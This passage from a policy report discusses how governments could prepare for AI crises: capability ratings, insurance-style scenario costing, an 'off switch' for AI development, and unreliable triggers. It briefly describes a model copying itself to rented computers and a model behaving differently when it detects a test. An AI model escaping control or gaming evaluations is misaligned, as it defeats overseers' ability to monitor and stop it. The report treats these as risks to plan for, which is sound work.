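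Raters then judge whether each capability would be relevant in a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and what harm it might do to others. In one scenario, a model copies itself to rented computers. Officials would have to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let them switch the computers off.

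The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two raters assessed each. They judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of them at once, with no substitute for any. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them worked. The assessments are the researchers' own judgements about events that have never happened, so the ranking is tentative. But two of their suggestions are easy enough to adopt anyway: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and finding out now which companies and foreign regulators it would have to call.

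Carpenter and colleagues want to attach probabilities and costs to scenarios. Under America's terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, one group could write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters could estimate the probability and cost of each. If the underwriters gave a scenario a 1 in 200 chance each year and a loss of $20 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, whereas an estimate based only on past events would be zero.

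This might help finance ministries, which have trouble valuing preparedness. The figure would still rest on judgement. A vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable, which is one reason to keep the writers and underwriters apart. Carpenter and colleagues think the method could also reduce exaggerated fears, because a catastrophe may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

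In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose preparing for a single, much more drastic response. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor advanced AI development and halt it if they ever decide to. They favour a halt, but argue that even people who don't should want the option. Their proposal separates a decision with major drawbacks from the preparations for it, as the employees' letter of July 2026 also did. But the preparations have drawbacks too. Governments would have to track specialised chips across borders, and a government that distrusts its rivals may see that as the first step towards the halt.

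### When a trigger is wrong

Many of these plans depend on triggers, which can raise false alarms or miss real dangers. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms make a rule less credible and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had the second problem when they paid out late for COVID-19.

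False alarms will be common if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about 84% of its alarms will be false.

Companies can also game a trigger. A developer might stop training just short of the legal limit on calculations, or choose tests that its model is likely to pass. The model might also behave differently if it detects a test. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder too. Mengesha reports that in experiments where groups had to pay to avoid a shared catastrophe, contributions collapsed when players did not know the threshold.

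The best way to handle unreliable triggers is to match the severity of the response to the trigger's accuracy. Halting a company's work for a year because of a test that is usually wrong would be hard to defend, but four-week reviews by outside experts might be justified if they caught 18 dangerous models, even with 98 false alarms. Regulators can make triggers harder to game by using several, including harm observed outside the laboratory, and by revising them on a fixed schedule. California's technology department has to reconsider every year which models and developers SB 53 should cover, and the ozone treaty grew stricter through similar reviews.

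Mengesha also proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would state in advance what they would do in a given scenario. They might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. They wouldn't have to agree on how likely the scenario was, and each would know what to expect from the others. But someone would have to decide whether the scenario had occurred, and companies that want to choose their own response have little reason to sign up unless a law or government contract requires it.
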